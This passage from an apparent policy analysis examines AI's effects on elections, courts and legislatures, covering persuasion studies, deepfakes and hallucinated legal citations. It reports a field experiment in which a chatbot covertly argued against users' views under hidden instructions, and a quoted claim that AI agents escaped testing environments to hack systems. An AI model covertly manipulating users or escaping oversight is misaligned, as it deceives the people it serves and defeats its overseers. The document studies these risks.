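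Researchers have also begun to measure whether AI can change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. This suggests that in elections, AI may be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. However, signing a petition during a paid survey is much easier than voting, and each extra supporter who votes changes the margin by only half as much as a switched vote.

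### When people choose their own conversations

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Participants in the Nature study also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters outside an experiment can end the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the Science study that it is unclear how many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion with a chatbot without being paid.

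The best evidence on hidden persuasion by chatbots comes from a field experiment that ended five weeks before the 2026 midterms. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first used it for a month for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally, while the other groups had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some people in those other groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

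The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When one survey question was treated as a ballot measure, the hidden campaign shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation shifted 21%.

The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service, 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the result, because people with more than twice as many of these conversations were no more persuaded. A passing mention probably persuades much less than a full argument. The open conversation also had a timing advantage, because participants answered the questions immediately afterward.

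When these results are applied to the race with an 8,000-vote lead, the outcome depends heavily on how many voters the persuader reaches. The table favors the persuader by assuming that every point of effect is a switch from one candidate to the other and that the effect lasts until people vote.

| Experiment | Effect on stated vote | People the campaign must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues: eight weeks of hidden persuasion, basic income | 1 point | More than 400,000 |
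| Lin and colleagues: one pro-Harris conversation, United States | 2.1 points | About 190,000 |
| Lin and colleagues: one pro-Carney conversation, Canada | 5 points | About 80,000 |
| Velez and colleagues: one open conversation, basic income | 21 points | About 19,000 |

If only a third of the American effect lasted until election day, the campaign would have to reach about 570,000 people instead of 190,000.

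People rarely start conversations about politics with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the lower rate, it would take 190 million conversations to produce 19,000 requests for advice on how to vote. The people who bring up politics are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their minds are the hardest to change.

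The hidden campaign seems to have little effect per person, but the owner of a popular chatbot might reach 400,000 voters in a large state without buying ads. That reach is the strongest reason not to dismiss the one-point result, and Velez and colleagues accept that such small effects could matter in a close race. Their estimate for the ballot measure ranges from 1.6 points against the campaign's side to 3.7 points in its favor, so the true effect could be zero. They also chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

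A company that pushed harder would risk discovery. People noticed in May 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Even the restrained chatbot in the field experiment made its users slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Chen and colleagues estimated in May 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the expense of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by conventional campaign methods. At those prices, persuading 4,000 voters would cost $192,000 to $296,000 by chatbot and $400,000 by conventional methods. That saving would hardly be decisive in a race for governor, and the researchers judged conventional methods much easier to expand. However, their estimate used older models, and they expected the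 risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

### The running of the vote in 2026

There is less evidence that AI has disrupted the running of an election than that it can persuade people. PBS News' *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) reported that, on the day of the November 2026 midterms, officials described voting problems in parts of the country but no verified malfeasance in the hours before polls closed. An election-day report cannot rule out a case like the voter-roll one, in which an office might take weeks to find out who changed its records, but eleven counties postponing their vote would probably have been noticed that day.

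Before election day, posts claimed that touchscreen machines in several states were flipping votes from Democrats to Republicans. According to Salina Post's *Misinformation about voting spreads just before Election Day* (2026), officials attributed nearly all of the complaints to user error or badly calibrated screens, and said there were no more complaints than in earlier years. Anyone blaming AI for procedural damage has to subtract this usual level of problems first.

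*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes a meeting of researchers held just before the midterms. At the meeting, Lia Merivaki of Washington State University presented survey data showing that election officials were mainly concerned about inaccurate AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology described a wide communication gap between AI companies and election offices, many of which lack the time or skills to use AI tools well. These are good reasons for planning and funding, but they do not show that AI delayed a ballot or closed a polling place.

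The voter-roll case has become easier to imagine. The journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), said that autonomous AI agents escaped their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. An agent that can break into a company's systems could presumably break into a poorly defended county database, which could damage an election without changing any voter's mind.

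### False information and fake images

False or misleading material is much better documented, partly because researchers can ask a chatbot a thousand questions and mark the answers. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on who may vote, and when, where and how. Some models refused to answer. Bode and Groome report that the answers given were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with consistently lower accuracy in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An overall average would hide the greater risk of a wrong answer for Spanish-speaking voters.

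An error rate of 5% to 8% is high for questions about where to vote, though it would be low for casual conversation. Bode and Groome also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In the race with 4,000,000 voters, 8% would be 320,000 people. If each asked one question, 16,000 to 25,600 of them would get a wrong answer, which is more than the 8,000-vote lead. But most would presumably check, already know better, or ask about something that could not make them lose their vote. The mistakes would also have to affect mainly one candidate's supporters to change the result. A large number of misinformed voters is therefore very weak evidence about who should have won, though it is a harm in its own right.

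Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied queries to Grok and conversations that ChatGPT users had donated, and found that between 5% and 18% were political. Among these, requests for facts, such as the date of an election, far outnumbered requests for a judgment, such as whom to support. This suggests that an accurate polling address matters to more users than balanced voting advice does. But if many people began asking chatbots whom to support, biased answers could do more than wrong addresses to change the result.

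Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested six chatbots on common election falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently rejected the conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, including material they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a suspicious picture is real may therefore get worse help than one who asks whether voting machines are rigged.

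In other tests before the midterms, several chatbots also produced realistic images of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, as Olorunnipa recounts in Political Wire. Such tests measure whether safeguards work, but they don't show how many of these images reached voters.

In 2024, the main worry was that deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, would flood the campaign. That year's presidential race was supposed to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). There were incidents, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, but campaigns spent very little on AI-generated advertising. Two years later, they spent $187 million promoting it, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).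 This was more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $62,000 at most. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed 90% of the 2026 ads.

Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted almost 170 AI-generated political ads by early October. Many did not disclose that they used AI, because the rules differ from state to state. An ad made with AI is not necessarily false, and total spending does not separate an ad that uses AI to draw a factory from one that shows an opponent saying words the opponent never spoke.

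Javaid (2026) is headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas, and Republicans lost up and down the ballot even though Republican groups used AI heavily. These results are decent evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one, since Talarico might have won by more without the fakes.

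The effect of AI ads also depends on what they are compared with. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary ads cost about $100 per person persuaded, so $187 million would persuade nearly 1.9 million people. If campaigns would otherwise have spent the money on conventional ads, the effect of AI is only the difference in how many people the two kinds of ad persuade. That difference could be close to zero even if the AI ads worked well.

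Fakes can also lead people to doubt what is real. Walker (2026) raises this worry in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, an article about a deepfake from the Texas race. This harm is separate from believing something false, and a voter can suffer it without ever seeing a fake.

### Whether AI personas would change the picture

Researchers who expect small effects base much of their argument on limited exposure. Velez and colleagues cite a September 2026 article by Felix Simon to argue that everyday AI use may offer few chances to persuade. Simon called AI a worryingly good persuader but advised readers not to panic yet. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee that people receive the message, but outside a survey, most voters are busy or uninterested, and many avoid politics when they can.

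Coordinated personas might reach voters without waiting for them to open a chatbot and mention the election. A persona can join a parents' group, reply to a complaint about school closures and come back the next day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. The field experiment on hidden persuasion did not test coordinated personas, because its chatbot could send messages only after a user had started a conversation.

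Existing experiments suggest that personas would gain more from reaching more people than from pretending to be human. Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a person to some participants and as an AI to others, and the two versions were equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. A persona might be more convincing after six months as a friendly neighbor, and so might 40 personas who seem to agree with one another, but the experiment could not measure either effect because each participant had only one short conversation with a single, unfamiliar chatbot.

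Many people reached in a comment thread will also scroll past the post, and for those who read it without replying, it is closer to a written message than to the nine-minute conversations in the Science study. Rival campaigns would presumably run personas too, and some of the effects would cancel out. On present evidence, a persona operation looks very unlikely to change a lopsided race. Moving the 1.25% needed in the persuasion case looks possible, but neither camp has the data to estimate the probability reliably.

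AI companies can sometimes stop such operations. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had halted an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary journalists in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent the journalists and write the stories. Legitimate outlets had published some of the stories before OpenAI stopped the operation.

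OpenAI could catch that operation because the operatives used its service. An operation that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers has no provider to detect it, and may be almost as persuasive. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and used a second model to pick its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in SB 53. Even if California added election offenses to the conduct list, the law would not cover an operation using a model of that size.

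## Harm to courts and legislatures: fabricated material and mass submissions

Reading what people send them is part of the job for judges and legislative staff, so they can't ignore a machine-written brief or letter as easily as a voter can scroll past a fake persona in a comment thread. These documents can therefore take up a court's or legislature's time even if they persuade nobody.

To decide a case properly, a court needs authentic evidence, real precedents, and a caseload small enough for someone to look at each case. A legislature needs to know what its constituents want and whether the people writing to it are constituents. The effort of writing used to protect both institutions a little. A legal brief might take a lawyer a day and a layperson several weekends, and a letter to a state senator took part of an evening. AI models have removed most of the work of writing these documents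 but much less of the work of reading them.

### How an invented precedent reaches a judge

Courts in the United States and Britain settle many questions by following earlier rulings, so a party who can cite a helpful precedent has an advantage. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a case holding that landlords must give 60 days' notice. Legal citations look much alike, with two names, a volume and page number, a court and a year, so a model that can't supply a real case can easily produce a convincing false one, known as a hallucination, which the tenant then copies into a motion.

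The landlord's lawyer then has to look for the case. Finding a real case takes a minute, but a lawyer who can't find the cited case will want to search several databases before accusing anybody of inventing it. The judge has to deal with the fake citation as well as the argument about notice. If the landlord has no lawyer, or the lawyer doesn't check, the invented case may end up in the judge's ruling, which other people may then cite.

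The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 personal injury suit against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that the plaintiff's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

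Experienced government lawyers have made the same kind of mistake. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference apparently came from an AI response to an internet search. A prosecutor's mistake is more worrying than a tenant's, because judges rely on prosecutors to get the law right and the other side may not be able to afford to check their citations.

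### What the count of fabricated citations shows

Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). It covers dozens of countries, but most of its entries come from American court records, which are easier to search. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analyzed the 1,492 American entries in the October version. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. The other 20 or so involved judges, prosecutors, expert witnesses and others.

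British figures look similar. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), classifies 64% of 100 entries under people representing themselves and 18% under lawyers. Almost a quarter of the entries come from employment tribunals, where many people argue their own cases. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

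Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court discussed hallucinated material and, with a few exceptions, found or implied that a party had relied on it. The database reliably shows that the problem exists and which kinds of people judges have caught. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about. It can't show whether lawyers are more careful than other people, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

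*The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal civil lawsuits, reports quarterly averages that work out at about 148,000 new suits a year since chatbots became common. As a rough comparison, all 1,492 American entries equal about 1% of one year's suits, though the entries span more than three years and include state as well as federal courts. The true number of affected cases could be several times higher and still be a small share. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered", and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem.

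The number of new cases also seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline.

Some of the 86-case fall from the first quarter to the third may be an illusion, because cases often enter the database late. The total rose by 150 between October 10 and Robert's article of November 23, but the database had only 117 cases from the whole fourth quarter. At least 30 or so of the additions must have been cases from earlier quarters, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise. Late additions could shrink the fall considerably, though it would take many to erase it.

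Better models may also change the kind of error rather than remove it. In Leiske v. Kidd, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

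A court clerk can check in seconds whether a case exists, but somebody has to read the case to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. If models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database could shrink while the work of checking each brief grows.

### Whether sanctions and checking are working

Judges have fined lawyers, made them pay the other side's costs, and barred them from practicing before the court. In June 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. In another case, a federal judge removed a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs for three filings with fictitious material, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

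These penalties are not typical. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction, and 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. The median payment was $3,000. Many of the other entries are warnings or orders to explain what happened.

The number of American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 12. The threat of sanctions did not prevent this large increase, though it may have limited it. AI use among lawyers was also growing quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

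Sanctions have less force against people who represent themselves. They have no license to lose and often little money, and many believed that the chatbot had found a real case. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called it a scandal that these tools had let down so many people who could not afford a lawyer. A person with a good claim can lose it by citing a fake precedent, which is also a failure of the court's procedure because the claim deserved a hearing.

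Checking before filing would help both groups. The nonprofit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. At least one state has amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The Fifth Circuit considered a rule on certifying AI use but declined to adopt it.

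Such a rule makes a careless lawyer easier to punish, because the lawyer has signed a false statement. It is less effective against a litigant who "verifies" the citations by asking the same chatbot whether they are real. Paid specialist tools don't fully solve the problem either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up documents before answering. Newer tools probably hallucinate less.

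A court could run every incoming document through an automatic citation checker. This would catch invented cases before a judge or an opponent spent time on them, whether or not a lawyer filed the document. Invented precedents are therefore one of the easier institutional harms to contain. A checker would not catch briefs that misdescribe real cases, and it would not reduce the number of lawsuits.

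### More lawsuits without lawyers

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share filed without a lawyer ("pro se") stayed near 11% for years, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The rise was concentrated in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, which a chatbot can draft well.

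People without lawyers filed about 23,000 federal suits a year from 2005 to 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in the part of 2026 counted by May. One in five complaints now contains AI-generated text, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*, which reports on the same study.

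The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise, but other things also changed after 2022. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) compares other litigants with prisoners, who also file many lawsuits without lawyers but presumably have much less access to chatbots. It finds that self-representation rose among other litigants relative to prisoners, mainly in the later years of AI adoption. If a change in court procedure or the economy had driven the rise, it should have affected prisoners too, at least to some extent.

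The same study found that in 2025 the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was 2.5 percentage points above its earlier average in contract cases, 1.5 points above in labor cases, and 0.5 points above in intellectual property cases. The share rose most in suits that require a lot of drafting. It fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in appeals over Social Security benefits, where representatives handle most cases and the law caps their fees.

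The rise seems to come mostly from people who would otherwise have had no lawyer and might not have sued at all. People who can get a representative cheaply still seem to use one. This pattern is hard to explain if chatbots simply make people in general more willing to sue.

### Telling overload from wider access

A court with more cases might be overloaded, serving people it used to shut out, or both, since a new litigant with a good claim still takes up a judge's time. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports Shah and Levy's warning that a surge in filings could overwhelm a system that needs human judgment at every stage. The number of pro se suits alone isn't enough to tell whether this has happened, so it helps to look at all suits.

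*The New Pro Se* gives quarterly averages for federal civil suits before and after generative AI became widely available. The totals below combine its figures for plaintiffs with and without lawyers.

| Average new suits per quarter | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs without lawyers | 4,152 | 6,423 | +54.7% |
| Plaintiffs with lawyers | 31,654 | 30,637 | −3.2% |
| All plaintiffs | 35,806 | 37,060 | +3.5% |

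The total rose by only 3.5%. Suits without lawyers may take more of a court's time, because judges have to work out what the plaintiff is claiming. If each takes twice as much work as a suit with a lawyer, the workload would have risen by about 9%, which is noticeable but not overwhelming. But these figures are averages, and the recent rise has been steep. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, people without lawyers filed 22.3% of federal civil suits, compared with an average of 16.9% for the whole period after the change.

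AI can also add to the work within each lawsuit, because a litigant with a chatbot can file a motion every week, answer every reply and ask the judge to reconsider every ruling. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases to study activity within lawsuits as well as the number of lawsuits. To identify overload, a court would need to know whether motions per case had risen and whether cases unrelated to AI were waiting longer. Longer delays in ordinary contract suits between companies with lawyers would be good evidence, especially if delays grew most in the courts where self-represented filings grew most.

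If wider access to the courts helps people, case outcomes should reflect it. Levy, quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, says self-represented litigants still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether people are getting substantively more justice. But with more people filing, more could be winning even at a low success rate. Suppose 5% of self-represented plaintiffs used to get something worthwhile, or about 208 people a quarter at the old volume. At the new volume, the same number would succeed if the rate fell to 3.2%. At any rate above that, more people would be getting something from the courts than before, even though more would also be losing.

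Winning in court is an incomplete measure because many suits end in settlements, which don't appear as wins in court records. A debt collector that would win by default against a debtor who didn't respond may offer better terms to one who files a competent answer. But a weak suit can also force a defendant to pay a settlement just to end the case.

The remedy for an overload of court filings depends on its source. If a few people file hundreds of motions each, judges can restrict their filings. If thousands of people each file one reasonable claim, courts need more clerks, simpler forms or better tools for reading filings. Higher filing fees would reduce the numbers in either case, but they would deter poor litigants with good claims before they deterred determined nuisance filers.

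The hypothetical court-filings case was deliberately worse than what the federal data show, because all the filings went to one court. The real increase has been spread over many courts and several years, so a national slowdown in the courts would be even less likely to meet SB 53's single-incident requirement.

### Fake recordings as evidence

Text from a chatbot makes a claim that someone can check, while a recording seems to let the judge or jury see or hear what happened. In American federal courts, a party that wants to use a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is genuine. It is often enough for a witness to testify that the voice is their brother's. This low standard made sense when a convincing fake took money and skill, but an honest witness may now mistake a fake voice for the brother's.

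In Texas, a federal grand jury indicted someone based on fabricated recordings that a confidential informant had given the government. The government later dropped the charges without explaining why on the public docket. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the truth came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The case is good evidence that prosecutors can miss a fake. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI, so the case is not good evidence that AI has already caused a wrongful indictment.

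Documented challenges are rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed judges in January 2026, and 15 of the 931 who responded (1.6%) said a litigant had challenged a photograph or recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen it happen only once. The figure could undercount fakes because it leaves out any that nobody questioned, or overcount them because some of the challenged material was presumably real. The survey did not cover state courts, which handle most family disputes. Brinsa mentions a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

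Detection of AI-generated material may not improve. In October 2026, a policy lawyer from OpenAI told the federal judiciary's evidence committee that she did not expect there to be a scientific method of detecting AI images. A product director from Meta told the same meeting that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both companies have an interest in promoting other solutions, such as labels that record a file's origin, but neither has much reason to exaggerate how well its products can deceive people.

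The committee has drafted a rule, 901(c), in case it decides that courts need one. Under the draft, a party who says a recording is an AI fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Just calling it a deepfake would not be enough. If the party does this, the side offering the recording must persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a witness who vouches for the recording will not usually meet this higher standard, because the witness may have been fooled too.

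The initial hurdle exists because false claims of fakery can do as much damage as fakes. If everyone knows that convincing fakes are easy to make, a guilty person can dismiss a real recording as AI-generated. Lawyers call this the "liar's dividend". If every party had to prove every video genuine, anyone could gain this advantage just by alleging a fake, and many trials would take longer. Kyla Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026) describes R. v. Medow, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

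However, the hurdle disadvantages poor defendants. A defendant who knows that a recording is fake may be unable to pay a forensic expert, and without one may find it hard to produce any evidence of fabrication. Brinsa lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested might count as evidence, including odd timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who handled it. A defendant could point out some of these without an expert, but only after getting access to the file's history, which the other side or a technology company may control.

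### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 707, another federal proposal, would hold AI output to the reliability standard that applies to a human expert's opinion. For example, if police ran a photograph through facial recognition software and an officer who didn't know how the software worked reported the match in court, prosecutors would have to show that the software's method was reliable. The rule covers only evidence known to come from AI, so it would not help a judge decide whether a video is fake.

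The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026 and received more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the ACLU, said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

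Furman's committee rewrote the rule but declined to advance it in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though a court could accept other proof, such as good validation tests, in exceptional circumstances. The judiciary's Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, sent the rule back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

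The committee would have to publish the new draft for comment again before adopting it. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Waiting is easier to defend for deepfakes than for Rule 707. The committee has few deepfake disputes to learn from, and a badly written rule might encourage false accusations. It has a draft rule to use if disputes become common, although the rulemaking process takes years. For the acknowledged AI evidence that Rule 707 would cover, commenters have told the committee that the problem is happening now, and defendants could face software output they cannot cross-examine.

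Ontario's courts may act sooner. The province's Civil Rules Committee has been drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

Deepfakes can harm courts even when no one submits them as evidence. One video showed Judge Jesse Furman, who leads the work on the deepfake rule, as a Nazi who had sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican", according to Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule*. Most viewers would recognize that as mockery. A plausible fake of a judge reading out a ruling would be more dangerous, and real courtroom footage might make one easier to produce. The federal judiciary's policymaking body raised deepfakes when it opposed two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms, Law360's *Judiciary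 Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports. If that argument succeeds, fear of deepfakes will have kept the public from watching federal hearings on video.

### Letters from people who may not exist

Legislators can't poll their constituents before every vote, so they use mail as a rough measure of opinion. People who write tend to care more than people who don't, but a letter used to show that at least one person had cared enough to write it. Interest groups have long weakened this signal by giving supporters a form letter to sign, but staff can recognize the identical wording and count the letters as one campaign. A model can give every letter its own street, family and complaint, which is how the trade association in the constituent-letters case made 200,000 letters look spontaneous.

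Fake letters can mislead a legislator about constituents' views even after staff discard most of them. Suppose 300 real constituents write about a bill, 180 in favor and 120 against, and a lobbying firm adds 1,500 fake letters against it. The mail is now 90% against a bill that most of the real writers support. If staff discard 80% of the fakes, 300 remain, and the mail is still 70% against. Staff would have to catch more than 96% of the fakes for supporters to be in the majority again.

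They would also have to avoid discarding real letters. A filter for AI-written text would discard many of them, because many real constituents use AI too. Someone who writes English as a second language may ask a chatbot to turn three angry sentences into a polite letter. A small charity may use one to summarize a 60-page bill and explain how it would affect a homeless shelter. Large companies already pay lobbyists to do this work. Discarding AI-written mail would therefore exclude some of the people who gain most from the technology, without reducing lobbyists' access.

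Whether the writer exists and holds the opinion matters more than who typed the words. An office that suspects a fake campaign could choose 400 letters at random and try to contact their supposed senders. At 15 minutes each, this would take 100 hours, compared with the 10,000 hours it would take staff to read all 200,000 letters in the constituent-letters case. If everyone could be reached, a sample of 400 would estimate the share of fakes to within about five percentage points. But many real people don't answer the phone, so the office would need to compare the response rate with the rate for ordinary mail.

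Contacting the senders would not expose every artificial campaign. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with a model made people considerably more likely to sign. A company could use the same method to get constituents to write letters, and those constituents would confirm their views when contacted. It is arguable whether this would harm the legislature, since campaigners have always asked supporters to write. The case for harm would be stronger if the chatbot had lied to constituents about the bill or hidden who was paying for it.

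### Comments on regulations

Legislatures leave many detailed rules to government agencies, which generally have to invite and consider public comments before issuing them. The volume was already large without any suggestion of fabrication. One revision of the national air-quality standard for fine particles took three years and required the agency to process 700,000 comments, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026). At three minutes each, reading them all would take 35,000 hours, or more than 17 years of one person's full-time work. Many of the comments were presumably near-identical, which would have saved a lot of that time, but that saving disappears if people use models to reword every copy.

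An agency is in some ways better protected than a legislator. It is supposed to weigh the arguments and evidence in comments rather than count them, so 50,000 copies of a weak argument should have no more weight than one. Even a comment from an invented engineer can help the agency if it points out a real error in an emissions estimate. The danger comes from comments that supply false facts, such as an invented nurse's account of invented patients. A flood of comments can also bury a useful one, or be used to delay a rule.

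Caputo thinks AI could make this process work better. Agencies could use models to process masses of comments, and courts, legislators and the public could use them to find the assumptions behind a decision in a record too long for anyone to read. This would restore some of the balance between the effort of writing and the effort of reading. Models could also help courts and legislative offices by sorting motions or grouping letters by argument.

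Reading letters faster does not establish who wrote them, though. If the constituents behind 200,000 letters are invented, even an accurate summary by a model will only describe the trade association's campaign. To prevent this, an office could accept mail only through a system that checks each writer's identity and address. That would stop most invented constituents, but it would also turn away some real ones, such as a tenant with no current identity document or an employee afraid to complain about a local factory under their own name.

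## Loss of public trust and gradual institutional decline

A fall in public trust does not prove that AI has damaged an institution. For example, a legislature that checks the identity of everyone who writes to it may learn more about its real constituents and do its work better as a result, but some of those constituents may resent the check and trust the legislature less. Steady trust is also not proof that an institution is sound.

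### Trust, trustworthiness and acceptance

Trust is a belief about an institution. A voter trusts a county election office if they expect it to count ballots honestly and competently. The office is trustworthy if it actually counts them that way, which depends partly on whether staff compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in. Acceptance is behavior. An election result is accepted when the losing candidate concedes and the losing voters let the winner govern, whatever they think of the count.

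Trust can fall even when an institution works well. Brewminate's *Misinformation and Radical Right Populism across 26 Countries* cites a 2023 survey in which 70% of Republicans believed Joe Biden's 2020 win was illegitimate, a false belief fueled by fraud claims from Republican politicians.

People can also keep trusting an institution that does poor work if they don't notice its errors. If a judge relies on an invented precedent and nobody notices, the court's reputation stays the same. News readers can miss errors too. In a survey experiment, *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people generally trusted AI-generated articles as much as human-written ones. Toxic language and clickbait headlines lowered their trust, and expert quotes raised it. These are reasonable clues to an article's reliability, but a model can avoid toxic language and invent an expert to quote.

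People often still accept an institution's decisions after they stop trusting it. A tenant who thinks the judge was biased will usually still move out by the date in the order. People can also refuse to accept a decision without having lost trust, as when a candidate privately believes the count but refuses to concede in the hope of a better deal.

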